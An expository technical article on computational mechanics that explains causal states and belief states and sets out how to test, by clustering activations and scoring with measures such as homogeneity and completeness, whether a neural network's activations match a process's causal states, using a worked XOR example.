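# Testing whether a neural network's activations match the causal states of a process

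## Causal states and what it means for activations to match them

A random process produces symbols one after another according to fixed probabilities. Two histories of the process belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for the future. Causal states are part of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction and structure that the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. Researchers now also use them as a reference point in studying neural networks.

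A network trained to predict the next symbol turns each history into a vector of numbers, called an activation, which it uses to make its prediction. Researchers who choose the process themselves can calculate its causal states without looking at any network. They can then group the same histories by causal state and by activation, and check whether the two groupings agree.

### Histories with the same future

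The standard mathematical account is that of Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*. They define a process as a sequence of random variables without beginning or end, …X₋₁X₀X₁…, each with values in a countable alphabet, together with a probability for every block of symbols. They also assume that the process is stationary, which means that these probabilities do not change with time. The history is the sequence of symbols seen so far and the future is everything that follows. Two histories u and v are causally equivalent when

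P(future | u) = P(future | v)

for every possible future, of whatever length. Every history is equivalent to itself, the relation runs both ways, and it carries over from one pair to the next, so it divides the histories into non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole set. Such a division is a partition, and its groups here are the causal states. One can think of a causal state as a set of histories or as the distribution over futures that those histories share.

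Shalizi gives simple examples in his notebook entry *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016). Independent coin tosses have a single causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds of future ones. A sequence that repeats with period p has p causal states, one for each phase. In a Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, the causal states usually correspond one to one with the states of the chain. By Shalizi's count, people have independently invented variations on this construction at least six times. The oldest he knows of is the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on causal explanation, which goes back to the 1960s.

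The words "of whatever length" matter because two histories can give the same distribution for the next symbol but different distributions for longer futures. Grouping histories by the distribution of the next symbol alone gives the next-token partition. Grouping them by the distribution of the next two symbols can split those groups but never mix them, so the new partition is called a refinement of the first. Looking three, four or more symbols ahead can split the groups further. The causal states are the limit of this series of refinements, where looking further ahead separates no more histories.

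### Why causal states are sufficient and minimal

Causal states are sufficient for prediction, meaning that someone who knows only the current causal state can forecast as well as someone who knows the entire history. This follows from the definition, since all histories in a state share one distribution over futures. The state and the full history therefore have the same mutual information with the future, which means they reduce uncertainty about it by the same number of bits on average. Shalizi cites a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick that the best strategy under any loss function needs only a sufficient summary of the data.

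The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so details of the history that the causal state discards cannot become relevant later. To see why, take two equivalent histories u and v and add the same symbol a to both. The probability of any event F after ua is the probability of "a, then F" after u, divided by the probability of a after u. Both of these probabilities are the same after v, because u and v are equivalent. F therefore has the same probability after ua and va, so ua and va belong to the same causal state.

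To see why the causal states are minimal, consider a rival partition in which one group contains histories from two different causal states. The forecast for that group is a weighted mixture of two different distributions. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty, and a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its components have on average. The rival partition therefore gives worse forecasts for futures of some length. Shalizi and Crutchfield conclude that, leaving aside histories of probability zero, any partition that predicts as well as the causal states must be a refinement of them. Splitting groups can only raise a partition's entropy, so the causal states have the lowest entropy of all fully predictive partitions, and any fully predictive partition with equally low entropy is the same partition. This lowest entropy is called the statistical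 complexity.

This result holds for predicting the whole future. If only the next L symbols matter, histories that give the same predictions for those symbols but different ones afterwards can be merged, which leaves fewer states without making the forecast worse. This seems to apply to a next-symbol predictor, which is much of why the test is interesting.

### The deterministic case

Computer science has an older version of causal equivalence that considers only whether each continuation is allowed, not how probable it is. For a language, meaning a set of strings, two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation either completes both to a string in the language or completes neither. The groups of equivalent prefixes are called Myhill–Nerode classes. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets out the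 main result that a finite automaton can recognise the language exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

It may take a long continuation to separate two classes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect-4 variant in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a model that picks a column at random proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because almost no column is full. A test that checks one move at a time would rate this model nearly perfect, although it has no information about the board.

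### A running example

A small process shows the same difficulty with probabilities. It emits two fair bits, then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Then it starts again. Each sequence begins with a marker just before the first three-bit block, so the position within a block is always known.

The histories fall into five groups. When a block has just ended, or only the marker has appeared, the next two bits are fair and independent of earlier blocks. These histories form state S. After the first bit of a block, the next bit is still fair, but the one after it depends on the first, so a first bit of 0 leads to state S0 and a first bit of 1 leads to state S1. After two bits, only their XOR matters. Blocks that begin with 00 or 11 lead to T0, where the next symbol is always 0, and blocks that begin with 01 or 10 lead to T1, where it is always 1.

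| Causal state | Position in the block | Share of positions | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Possible next two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | start | 1/3 | 1/2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| S0 | after a first bit of 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 00, 11 |
| S1 | after a first bit of 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 01, 10 |
| T0 | after two equal bits | 1/6 | 0 | 00, 01 |
| T1 | after two unequal bits | 1/6 | 1 | 10, 11 |

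Within each row, the listed pairs are equally likely. No two rows have the same pairs, so the distribution over the next two symbols is enough to distinguish all five states. The shares are long-run frequencies, and their entropy is (1/3) log₂ 3 + (4/6) log₂ 6, or about 2.25 bits.

Looking one symbol ahead is not enough to distinguish all the causal states. S, S0 and S1 all make 0 and 1 equally likely as the next symbol, so the next-token partition has only three groups: {S, S0, S1}, {T0} and {T1}. Its entropy is about 1.25 bits, exactly one bit less than that of the causal states. The missing bit is the information about whether a block has just begun and, if not, what its first bit was.

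A theorem in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) provides a check on the derivation. The states of a finite generator are exactly the causal states of its process if three conditions hold: every state can reach every other, each state and symbol together allow at most one next state, and any two states give different probabilities to some string. The five-state machine meets all three conditions.

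Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, describe the version without the marker, the random-random-XOR process, and count 36 causal states. Five are the recurrent states in the table. The other 31 are transient states, which apply while an observer who arrived mid-stream is still working out where the blocks begin. A history that consists of a single 0 therefore belongs to S0 in the marked process but to a transient state in the unmarked one. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make the general point, for agents and their surroundings, that one has to settle which process a learned state belongs to before asking whether it is a predictive state.

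### Two tests for an activation map

Any function on histories partitions them by grouping those with the same value. A network provides one such function, a(u), which is the activation after history u. In a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden vector, a(u) is the hidden vector after the last symbol. In a transformer, which processes all positions of a sequence together and lets each draw on earlier ones, a(u) is the vector at the last position, in whichever layer or layers the researcher selects.

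The division of the histories by activation is the activation partition. The division of the same histories by causal state is the reference partition. Activations are real-valued vectors and rarely agree to the last decimal, so in practice the activation partition also depends on a rule for when two vectors count as the same. Suppose for now that such a rule is in place, and write c(u) for the causal state of u. The claim that the activations match the causal states then splits into two tests:

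- **Same-future test:** if c(u) = c(v), then a(u) = a(v).
- **Different-future test:** if c(u) ≠ c(v), then a(u) ≠ a(v).

Either test alone is trivial to pass. A network whose activation never changes passes the same-future test on any process, and one that gives every history a different activation passes the different-future test.

Tests of network behaviour have the same two-sided form. For sequence models of deterministic automata, Vafa, Chen and colleagues check two requirements: sequences that reach the same state should allow the same continuations ("compression"), and sequences that reach different states should not ("distinction"). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapt a model to many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. They measure how often its new predictions agree for inputs in the same state and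 how often they differ for inputs in different states, and liken the two measures to precision and recall. Both methods use the model's outputs, while partition matching uses its activations, which may contain distinctions that do not appear in the output.

### The four outcomes

Two tests with two results each give four cases, and the XOR process has a simple instance of every one.

If both tests succeed, the activation partition equals the reference partition. The network has five distinct activations, one each for S, S0, S1, T0 and T1, and each activation identifies the causal state of the history that produced it but nothing more about that history.

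If only the different-future test succeeds, the activation partition is a strict refinement. For example, a network that keeps both bits of a block until the XOR has appeared separates 00 from 11 and 01 from 10. This makes seven groups instead of five and raises the entropy from about 2.25 to 2.58 bits, but the extra third of a bit does not improve prediction. Such a network is still sufficient, because its activation determines the causal state, but it is not minimal. A network with a unique activation for every history also falls in this category, which therefore ranges from a near match to a plain copy of the input.

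If only the same-future test succeeds, the activation partition is coarser than the reference partition, and the activations have lost information. The next-token partition is an example. Its merged group {S, S0, S1} contains wrong merges, which are pairs of histories with different futures that the activations do not distinguish. This merging does not affect predictions of the next symbol, but it raises the average uncertainty about the next two symbols from 4/3 bits, given the five causal states, to 5/3 bits. The uncertainty rises because the distributions for S, S0 and S1 combine into one in which all four pairs of symbols are equally likely.

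Both tests can also fail together. Suppose the activations reflect only the position in the block and the most recent symbol. Blocks that begin 00 and 11 then have different activations, although both lead to T0. Blocks that begin 00 and 10 share an activation, although the first leads to T0 and the second to T1. Counting the groups reveals little about which histories are in them. Leaving out the bare start marker, this network has six groups, close to the correct five, but its forecast of the XOR is no better than a guess.

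### Why a good predictor need not match

Training on next-symbol prediction puts some pressure on a network to separate different futures, even those that begin with the same next-symbol odds. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A difference that has no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, and a network that has discarded the difference will predict that later symbol badly. A recurrent network that predicts the XOR process perfectly has to pass the different-future test, because only its hidden vector passes from one step to the next. If that vector were the same after a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1, the same second bit would update it in the same way, and the network would make the same forecast in two situations where the correct forecasts are opposite.

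The argument is weaker for transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A transformer can look back at the first bit when it needs to compute the XOR, so the activation at a single position and layer does not have to hold the full causal state. They suggest that the layers at a position should together contain this information, and treat this as a hypothesis to test. Their experiments concern belief states, which are probability distributions over a generator's hidden states given the history.

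The usual next-symbol loss puts no comparable pressure on a network to pass the same-future test, because it has no explicit penalty for retaining information about the past. Still and colleagues show the effect of such a penalty in their own method, which looks for a partition that carries as much information as possible about the future, less a penalty for the information it retains about the past. The causal states score better than every other fully predictive partition under any positive penalty, but all fully predictive partitions tie when the penalty is zero. The seven-group network above can therefore reach the same loss as the five-group one, and whether training favours one of them depends on the architecture, the optimiser and any regularisation. Marzouk examines the long-standing hypothesis that recurrent networks tend to form clusters corresponding to automaton states, using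 networks trained on regular languages.

Even a strong guarantee about a network's predictions does not show that its activations match the causal states. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that optimising next-token prediction in a recurrent network can produce a model whose continuations are hard to distinguish from real ones. For any k, no algorithm of bounded description length that examines only the next k tokens can tell the two apart. The theorem covers the text a network generates, but two networks can generate identical text while their activations group histories differently, so the activations have to be tested separately. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026), for instance, clusters transformer activations and compares the clusters with the known hidden states of the generator.

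## Building the reference partition of histories

Calculating the reference partition starts with a generator, a machine that moves between N hidden states and emits one symbol with each move. Each symbol x has a matrix M(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The calculation turns each history into probabilities for the hidden state, then turns those into probabilities for the future. It groups histories that give the same probabilities for the future.

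### From a history to a belief

Write the belief state, an observer's probabilities for the hidden states given the history, as a row vector η. When the next symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηM(x) / sum(ηM(x))

The numerator gives, for each hidden state, the probability that the machine emits x and ends up in that state. These probabilities sum to the total probability of x, so dividing by that total makes the new beliefs add up to 1. If the observer knows which state the machine started in, the first belief assigns probability 1 to that state. Otherwise, the first belief is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the machine spends in each state.

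Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, use this update to search for beliefs. They start a list with the first belief, update it on every symbol that has non-zero probability, add any new beliefs to the list, and repeat with those until no new ones appear.

In the XOR process without the start marker, the observer has to work out the state gradually. The beliefs along the history 0010 are as follows.

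| History | S | S0 | S1 | T0 | T1 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in third place rules out a block starting with 00, because a 0 would have followed. The final 0 rules out a block starting with 01, because a 1 would have followed. The last two symbols, 10, must therefore have started a block, so the state is T1.

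### From beliefs to futures

Histories with the same belief give the same probabilities for the future, but histories with different beliefs may do so too. Jurgens and Crutchfield give an extreme example in which a two-state generator of a fair coin process has infinitely many beliefs. All of them give the same probabilities for the next symbol, so the process has a single causal state. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to check for. The check matters here because a partition by belief would then require distinctions that have no predictive value.

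For a finite generator, two beliefs that assign the same probability to every continuation of N − 1 symbols agree on all futures. This is because the probability of any continuation is a weighted sum of the entries of η, with weights that depend only on the continuation. At most N such lists of weights can be linearly independent, and every list is a linear combination of those for continuations of up to N − 1 symbols.

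If the horizon L is too short, it can merge histories that should be separate. In the marked XOR process, L = 1 gives only the next-token partition, and L = 2 is enough to separate all five states. Without the marker, L = 2 fails to distinguish an observer who has seen nothing from one who knows that the state is S, because both give each pair of symbols a probability of 1/4. Their forecasts first differ at the third symbol. From S, the triples 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 1/4, and no others can occur. With no history, those four have probability 1/6 each and the other four have 1/12 each. Working through the weights shows that L = 3 separates every pair of beliefs in this process.

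Next-symbol forecasts alone are also enough to build the full partition. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, use the fact that a partition is sufficient for the whole future if it predicts the next symbol as well as the full history does, and if the current group and the next symbol together determine the next group. The next-token partition of the marked XOR process fails the second condition. Adding a 0 to a history in the group {S, S0, S1} can lead to S0, T0 or T1, which are in three different groups. Splitting the group by destination gives the five causal states in one pass.

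### Why hidden-state labels test the wrong target

We can skip this procedure and label each history with the generator's actual hidden state only when the history determines that state. The simple nonunifilar source, a small generator with two hidden states, A and B, shows how these labels can be wrong otherwise. From A, it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, also with equal probability.

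After a 0, the machine is in state A, but each 1 that follows leaves it unclear whether the machine has moved to B. If n ones have followed the last 0, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) for A and n/(n + 1) for B, so the next symbol is 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)). For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, this probability is 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8. Each value of n therefore defines a separate causal state. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, note that the process has countably infinitely many causal states, although the generator has only two states. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) traces this difference to state A, where the symbol 1 can lead to two different states.

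A perfect predictor would score worse on both tests if histories were labelled by hidden state. The history 0111 has the label A in a quarter of its occurrences and B in the rest, but activations computed from the history are the same each time. The histories 01 and 0111 can both have the label B even though their futures differ, so a network that separates them would appear to fail the same-future test. The problem also arises outside contrived generators. In the three sets of four-state processes that X used, even exact Bayesian inference identifies the hidden state only 56%, 52% and 38% of the time.

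### Histories that have not yet revealed the state

The first four beliefs in the table above are transient, and the fifth is recurrent. *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) uses the term "synchronizing word" for a history that leaves no doubt about the state, such as 0010.

Synchronizing to the XOR process can take many symbols, because a wrong guess about the block boundaries has a 1/2 chance of surviving each further block. The third bit it predicts is right by chance half the time. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) finds the same rate in the slowest-decaying part of the excess uncertainty about the next symbol. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this process had a window of ten symbols and no start marker. Counting the wrong alignments that survive ten symbols shows that histories of that length are still transient with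 probability 59/192, or about 31%.

Authors disagree about whether transient classes count as causal states. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* counts them, as Crutchfield and Ellison did, whereas Shalizi and Shalizi remove them and say they are never true causal states. The disagreement comes from the length of the past considered. Transient classes have probability zero given an infinitely long past, but a network has to predict from every finite history it reads. A test should therefore either give transient histories their own groups or leave them out and report the omission. Assigning each one to its most probable recurrent state would wrongly merge histories in the reference.

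Some processes have finitely many recurrent states, but an observer may never identify the current one with certainty. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the observer can keep forming new beliefs about the state as the history grows. An exact partition of finite histories can therefore have very many groups, even when the process looks simple.

### When there are infinitely many states

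The Mess3 process, which Shai and colleagues also used, has infinitely many recurrent causal states too. It has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. At each step, the process stays in its current hidden state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

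If the three states start out equally likely, the history A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), AB gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and BA gives roughly (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). No symbol ever determines the state with certainty, and the order of past symbols continues to affect the belief. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), the process has uncountably many causal states. Plotted in the triangle of possible beliefs, they form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with smaller triangles missing at every scale.

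Exact groups are of little use when every tested history has its own causal state. There are then no same-future pairs to test, and a network that gives every history a different activation matches the reference perfectly. One alternative is to compare distances rather than groups, testing whether histories with similar futures have similar activations.

The other option is to form groups by a stated rule. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into cubes of side ε and treat each occupied cube as one state. They show that the predictive information lost shrinks at least in proportion to ε when ε is small, because nearby beliefs give similar predictions. If the process has finitely many causal states, a small enough ε recovers them exactly. Otherwise, the number of groups keeps growing as the cubes shrink. For one of their three-state generators, the belief set has a fractal dimension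 of about 1.9, so halving ε multiplies the number of occupied cubes by about 3.7.

The number of states then depends on the grid as much as on the process, so a result means little without the value of ε. Two nearly equal beliefs can also fall on opposite sides of a cube boundary, so repeating the test with a shifted grid seems sensible.

### Estimating the partition from data

Sometimes nobody knows the generator, and the reference has to come from counts in a long sequence. The standard method is causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR), from Shalizi and Shalizi, the second of whom later published as Klinkner. It starts by assuming a single state and works as follows:

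1. Take the histories in a state and extend each one by an older symbol. Test whether the extension changes the distribution of the next symbol.
2. If it does, move the longer history to an existing state with a matching distribution, or create a new state if none matches.
3. Continue up to a maximum history length L. (This L counts symbols back into the past, unlike the future horizon above.)
4. Remove transient states, then split the remaining ones until state and symbol together determine the next state.

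The user chooses L and the significance level α, which is the probability that a single test finds a difference where there is none. CSSR converges on the right partition as the data grow if the process has finitely many causal states, its conditional probabilities do not change over time, and every state contains some identifying history of length L or less. Under these conditions, the probabilities of wrongly joining and wrongly splitting any two given histories both go to zero.

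More data cannot make up for an L that is too small. In the unmarked XOR process, the shortest histories that identify S have five symbols, so CSSR needs L to be at least 5. But if L is too large, there are too few observations of each history. With N observations and k symbols, the expected count for each combination of history and next symbol is about N/k^(L+1). *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (Kimpson and O'Leary, 2026) applied CSSR to the waiting times between radio flashes from space, using L = 5 and α = 0.001. Its longest sequence had 1,613 waiting times, which gives about 25 per combination for two symbols but only 0.4 for four. At such low counts, the test is unreliable and can create spurious states. With very coarse symbols, the test sometimes made the opposite error and found no difference in data that did have structure.

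Shalizi and Shalizi measured the small-sample errors on the even process, a two-state process in which one symbol occurs only in runs of even length. At α = 0.001, CSSR never found the right states from 100 symbols, found them only sporadically from 1,000, and consistently found two states from 10,000.

Noise causes a deeper problem because it can turn a process with finitely many causal states into one with infinitely many. In *Picking Up the Pieces*, Henter and Kleijn (2013) took a two-state process that switches between two symbols with probability 1/3 and replaced each symbol, with probability 0.2, by one drawn at random. An observer of the noisy process can't be sure of the latest true symbol, so older symbols become informative and the number of causal states becomes infinite. Given more than 100,000 symbols, CSSR never returned the original two states and typically gave larger models.

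Their variant, robust causal states, caps the sample size used in the statistical test, so small differences never become significant however much data there is. It recovered the original two states in all 200 trials at every sample size of a million symbols or more, and for histories shorter than seven symbols it needed only about 10,000. They prove that the variant works, with a suitable setting of the test, if the noise shifts each next-symbol distribution by less than a quarter of the smallest distance between states.

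However, the variant recovers the partition of the clean process. A network trained on the noisy symbols predicts best if it keeps the finer distinctions that the variant ignores. If we used the two-state partition as the reference, we would count these useful distinctions as unnecessary splitting. It is better to treat this partition as an approximation with a stated resolution, like the cubes above.

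Incomplete data also cause difficulty because "no conflict observed" is not transitive, so it does not define a partition. Suppose that in data from the marked XOR process, histories u and w are followed only by 0, and history v only by 1. After that 0, u continues with 0 and w with 1, so u and w conflict. But v conflicts with neither in the data, so it could be grouped with either one. Inoue (2026), in *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction*, encounters this problem in a simulation of five interacting agents. He draws a graph that links every conflicting pair of configurations and looks for the smallest number of groups with no link inside any of them, which is 692 for 2,562 configurations.

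More than one grouping may reach this kind of minimum, and v above could go in either group. When testing a network, it is safer to leave out such undecided pairs. Grouping histories because a test finds no significant difference between them has the same weakness. When a history matches several existing states, CSSR puts it in the one with the closest distribution, which is practical but does not show that the history and the state have the same distribution over futures.

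### Choosing which histories to test

The results of a test also depend on how much weight each history gets. Shai and colleagues recorded activations for every possible input sequence. Mess3 has 59,049 possible sequences of ten symbols, so if each counts once, a run of ten As has a weight of 0.0017%. The process itself produces that run about 2.6% of the time, some 1,500 times as often. Weighting by probability shows how well the match holds on typical data. Equal weighting gives more influence to unusual histories, where a mismatch may only mean that the network had few training examples.

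Rare states need oversampling because the number of pairs of histories in the same state is proportional to the square of that state's probability. In the simple nonunifilar source, the state with n ones since the last 0 has probability (n + 1)/2^(n+2). A random sample of 1,000 histories contains about 31,000 pairs that both end in 0, but only three or four pairs with ten ones since the last 0. If the network got all of those three or four wrong, an overall average would hardly change. Drawing similar numbers of histories from each state avoids this problem, and the average can still be weighted by the states' true probabilities.

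The pairs also need to separate the effect of state from the effects of last symbol and length. A network's activation usually reflects the latest symbol, and in a transformer it may also reflect the position in the sequence. If most same-state pairs end in the same symbol and have the same length, their activations may be similar for those reasons alone. In the marked XOR process, 00 and 10111 make a good same-state pair because both lead to T0 but they differ in last symbol and length. For the different-future test, 00 and 10 make a good pair because they have the same last symbol and length but lead to different states, T0 and T1.

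The process sometimes limits which pairs are available. Every history in S0 ends in 0, so pairs from that state can differ only in length and in earlier symbols, as 0 and 0110 do. Some different-state pairs should also share a position in the block, since a network that only counted symbols in threes could tell S from T0 without computing any XOR.

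## Clustering activations and scoring the match

Both tests need a rule for when two activations count as the same, and clustering provides one. A clustering algorithm sorts the unlabeled activation vectors into groups of nearby vectors, and these groups form the activation partition. The researcher then counts how many histories from each causal state fall into each cluster and condenses the counts into a score. The choice of score matters because some scores respond only to wrong merges, some only to unnecessary splits, and many add the two together.

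### From activations to clusters

For a recurrent network, the hidden vector is the obvious thing to cluster. For a transformer, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) proposes the activations just before unembedding, the final step that converts a vector into next-symbol probabilities. This is risky when comparing clusters with causal states. In the XOR process, the next symbol has the same odds in states S, S0 and S1, so a transformer that predicts the process perfectly could have the same final vector in all three, even if an earlier layer separates them. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) avoids choosing a layer by joining the outputs of all attention and feedforward sublayers into one long vector. Another option is to test every layer separately. Anyone who reports only the best layer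 should pick it using different histories from those used for the final score.

The most common algorithm is k-means, and the user sets the number of clusters, k. It places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. According to *Clustering*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, the result may be only a local optimum that depends on where the centres started. People therefore usually run k-means several times and keep the result whose vectors lie closest to their centres.

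DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It finds vectors that have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a given radius, and joins neighbouring dense regions into clusters of any shape. The radius is a tolerance, so choosing it involves the same questions as choosing any other tolerance. Mean shift moves its centres towards where vectors are densest. Its bandwidth sets the size of the region it searches, and a smaller bandwidth gives more clusters.

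It is better to run k-means with a range of k, from the number of causal states up to several times that number, because setting k equal to the number of states can wrongly merge activations that the network keeps separate. For example, if the seven distinct activations of the network that keeps both bits of a block until the XOR has appeared form seven tight clumps, k-means with k = 5 has to put some clumps together. The result is correct only if it joins the two clumps of T0 and the two clumps of T1, and k-means favours those pairs only if they happen to lie close together.

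DBSCAN poses a different problem because it labels isolated vectors as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered activations from the language model gpt-oss-20b, using one vector per sentence of its reasoning. HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN, labelled 77.1% of the vectors as noise, and the study used k-means for its main analysis. Leaving out the noise vectors restricts the score to the histories that were easiest to cluster. Putting them all in one group creates wrong merges, and giving each its own group creates splits. A score for a density-based method means little unless the researcher reports how the noise vectors were treated and how many there were.

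The final score should be computed on histories that weren't used for clustering. X fits k-means on 60% of the sequences, uses the same sequences to decide which hidden state each cluster represents, and fixes the clusters and their labels before evaluating separate sequences. K-means assigns each new activation to the cluster with the nearest centre. Held-out scoring is especially useful when there are many small clusters, because a cluster fitted to one vector can't mix two causal states during fitting, but the new histories assigned to it may well come from two.

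In a small process, the split also has to keep the same history from appearing in both sets. The marked XOR process has only 64 possible sequences of nine symbols, so randomly splitting a few thousand sequences would put nearly all 64 in both sets.

The score describes only the histories the researcher tests, however many there are. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, assigns every string the same weight as a given probabilistic automaton does.

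### Matching clusters to states one to one

All the scores are computed from a table in which n_ij is the number of histories in causal state i and cluster j. The total in state i is a_i, the total in cluster j is b_j, and the total number of histories is N. If histories have unequal weights, the entries are sums of weights.

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the table does not show which cluster should stand for S0. One solution is to pair clusters with states in whatever way gives the most agreement:

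matched accuracy = (1/N) × max over pairings π of Σ_j n_π(j),j

Each state can be paired with only one cluster. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best set of pairs without trying every one. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes this method for equal numbers of clusters and classes. If there are more clusters than states, every history in the unpaired clusters counts as an error.

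Matched accuracy therefore penalises refinements. In the seven-group network, T0 and T1 each occupy two equal clusters, and only one cluster in each pair can be matched. The accuracy is 5/6, although every cluster contains a single causal state. Suppose another network encodes both the causal state and the first two bits of the previous block. Those bits are independent of the current state, so each state splits into four equal clusters, only one of which can be matched. This 20-group network could forecast perfectly, but its matched accuracy is 1/4. The next-token partition scores higher, at 2/3, even though it loses one bit of predictive information.

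*V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) describes a related weakness, the "problem of matching". A score of this kind ignores how the unmatched histories are grouped, so very different clusterings can get the same score. For the XOR process, the six-group network from earlier, whose activations reflect only the position in the block and the latest symbol, has a matched accuracy of 2/3, the same as the next-token partition. Yet the next-token partition predicts the next symbol perfectly, while the six-group network can only guess the XOR.

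Purity is the score without the one-to-one rule, so several clusters can match the same state. Both refinements have a purity of 1. But purity doesn't penalize unnecessary splits, so a network that gives every history its own activation also scores 1.

### Homogeneity, completeness and ambiguity

Rosenberg and Hirschberg's solution is to measure the two kinds of error separately, using entropy. Let C be the causal state of a randomly chosen history and K its cluster. The uncertainty about the causal state that remains once the cluster is known is

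H(C|K) = −Σ_ij (n_ij/N) log₂(n_ij/b_j)

and swapping the roles of C and K gives H(K|C), the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once the causal state is known. Rosenberg and Hirschberg divide each by its largest possible value and subtract from 1:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K)/H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K|C)/H(K)

If a denominator is zero, the score is 1 by definition. Homogeneity equals 1 exactly when no cluster contains histories from two causal states, so only wrong merges lower it. Completeness equals 1 exactly when each causal state lies within one cluster, so only splits lower it. Homogeneity corresponds to the different-future test and completeness to the same-future test.

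The next-token partition merges causal states without splitting any, so its completeness is 1 and H(C|K) is the one bit by which its entropy falls short of H(C). H(C) is about 2.25 bits, so the homogeneity is 1 − 1/2.25, or about 0.56. In the seven-group network, H(C|K) is zero, so the homogeneity is 1. H(K|C) is the extra third of a bit that this network keeps, and H(K) is 2.58 bits, so the completeness is 1 − 0.33/2.58, or about 0.87.

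Weighted ambiguity is a close relative of homogeneity. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, define it as the average entropy of the states within a cluster, with each cluster weighted by its size and logarithms taken to base |Q|, the number of states:

weighted ambiguity = −Σ_j (b_j/N) Σ_i (n_ij/b_j) log_|Q|(n_ij/b_j)

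The score is H(C|K) divided by log₂|Q|, so 0 is best and 1 is worst. It equals 1 minus homogeneity when all the states are equally common. It is 1/log₂ 5, or about 0.43, for the next-token partition and 0 for both refinements.

Muškardin and colleagues deliberately ignore splits because they want to extract automata from networks, and for that a clean clustering with too many groups is more useful than a small one that mixes states. They therefore report the number of clusters separately. Readers need that number to interpret the score, which tends to improve as clusters are added, until every data point has its own cluster. Rosenberg and Hirschberg had already criticised an older measure with the same formula for this.

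### Scores that blend the two errors

Many studies report a single number that covers both errors. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg also allow unequal weights. Normalised mutual information (NMI) starts from I = H(C) − H(C|K), the information that cluster and causal state share. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, use the version

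NMI = I / √(H(C)H(K))

Another version divides by the ordinary average of the two entropies, and a line of algebra shows that it is identical to the V-measure.

Variation of information adds the two leftover uncertainties, H(C|K) + H(K|C). It is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, shows that it can be read as the length of a two-step route between the partitions. The first step splits the groups of one partition until each piece lies within a single group of the other, and the second merges the pieces into the other partition. Each step contributes one of the two terms, so reporting the terms separately shows the two errors. The distance has no fixed upper limit, and Meilă proves that no measure with a fixed limit can share all of its additive properties.

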